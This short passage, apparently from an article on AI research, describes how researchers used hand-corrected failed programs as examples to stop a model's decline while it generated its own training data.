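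The researchers stopped the decline with a little human work. For each type of question on which the model was not improving, they took a failed program and corrected its reasoning by hand. They then gave the model these corrected programs as examples while it generated new training data, and it improved on all but a few types of question.
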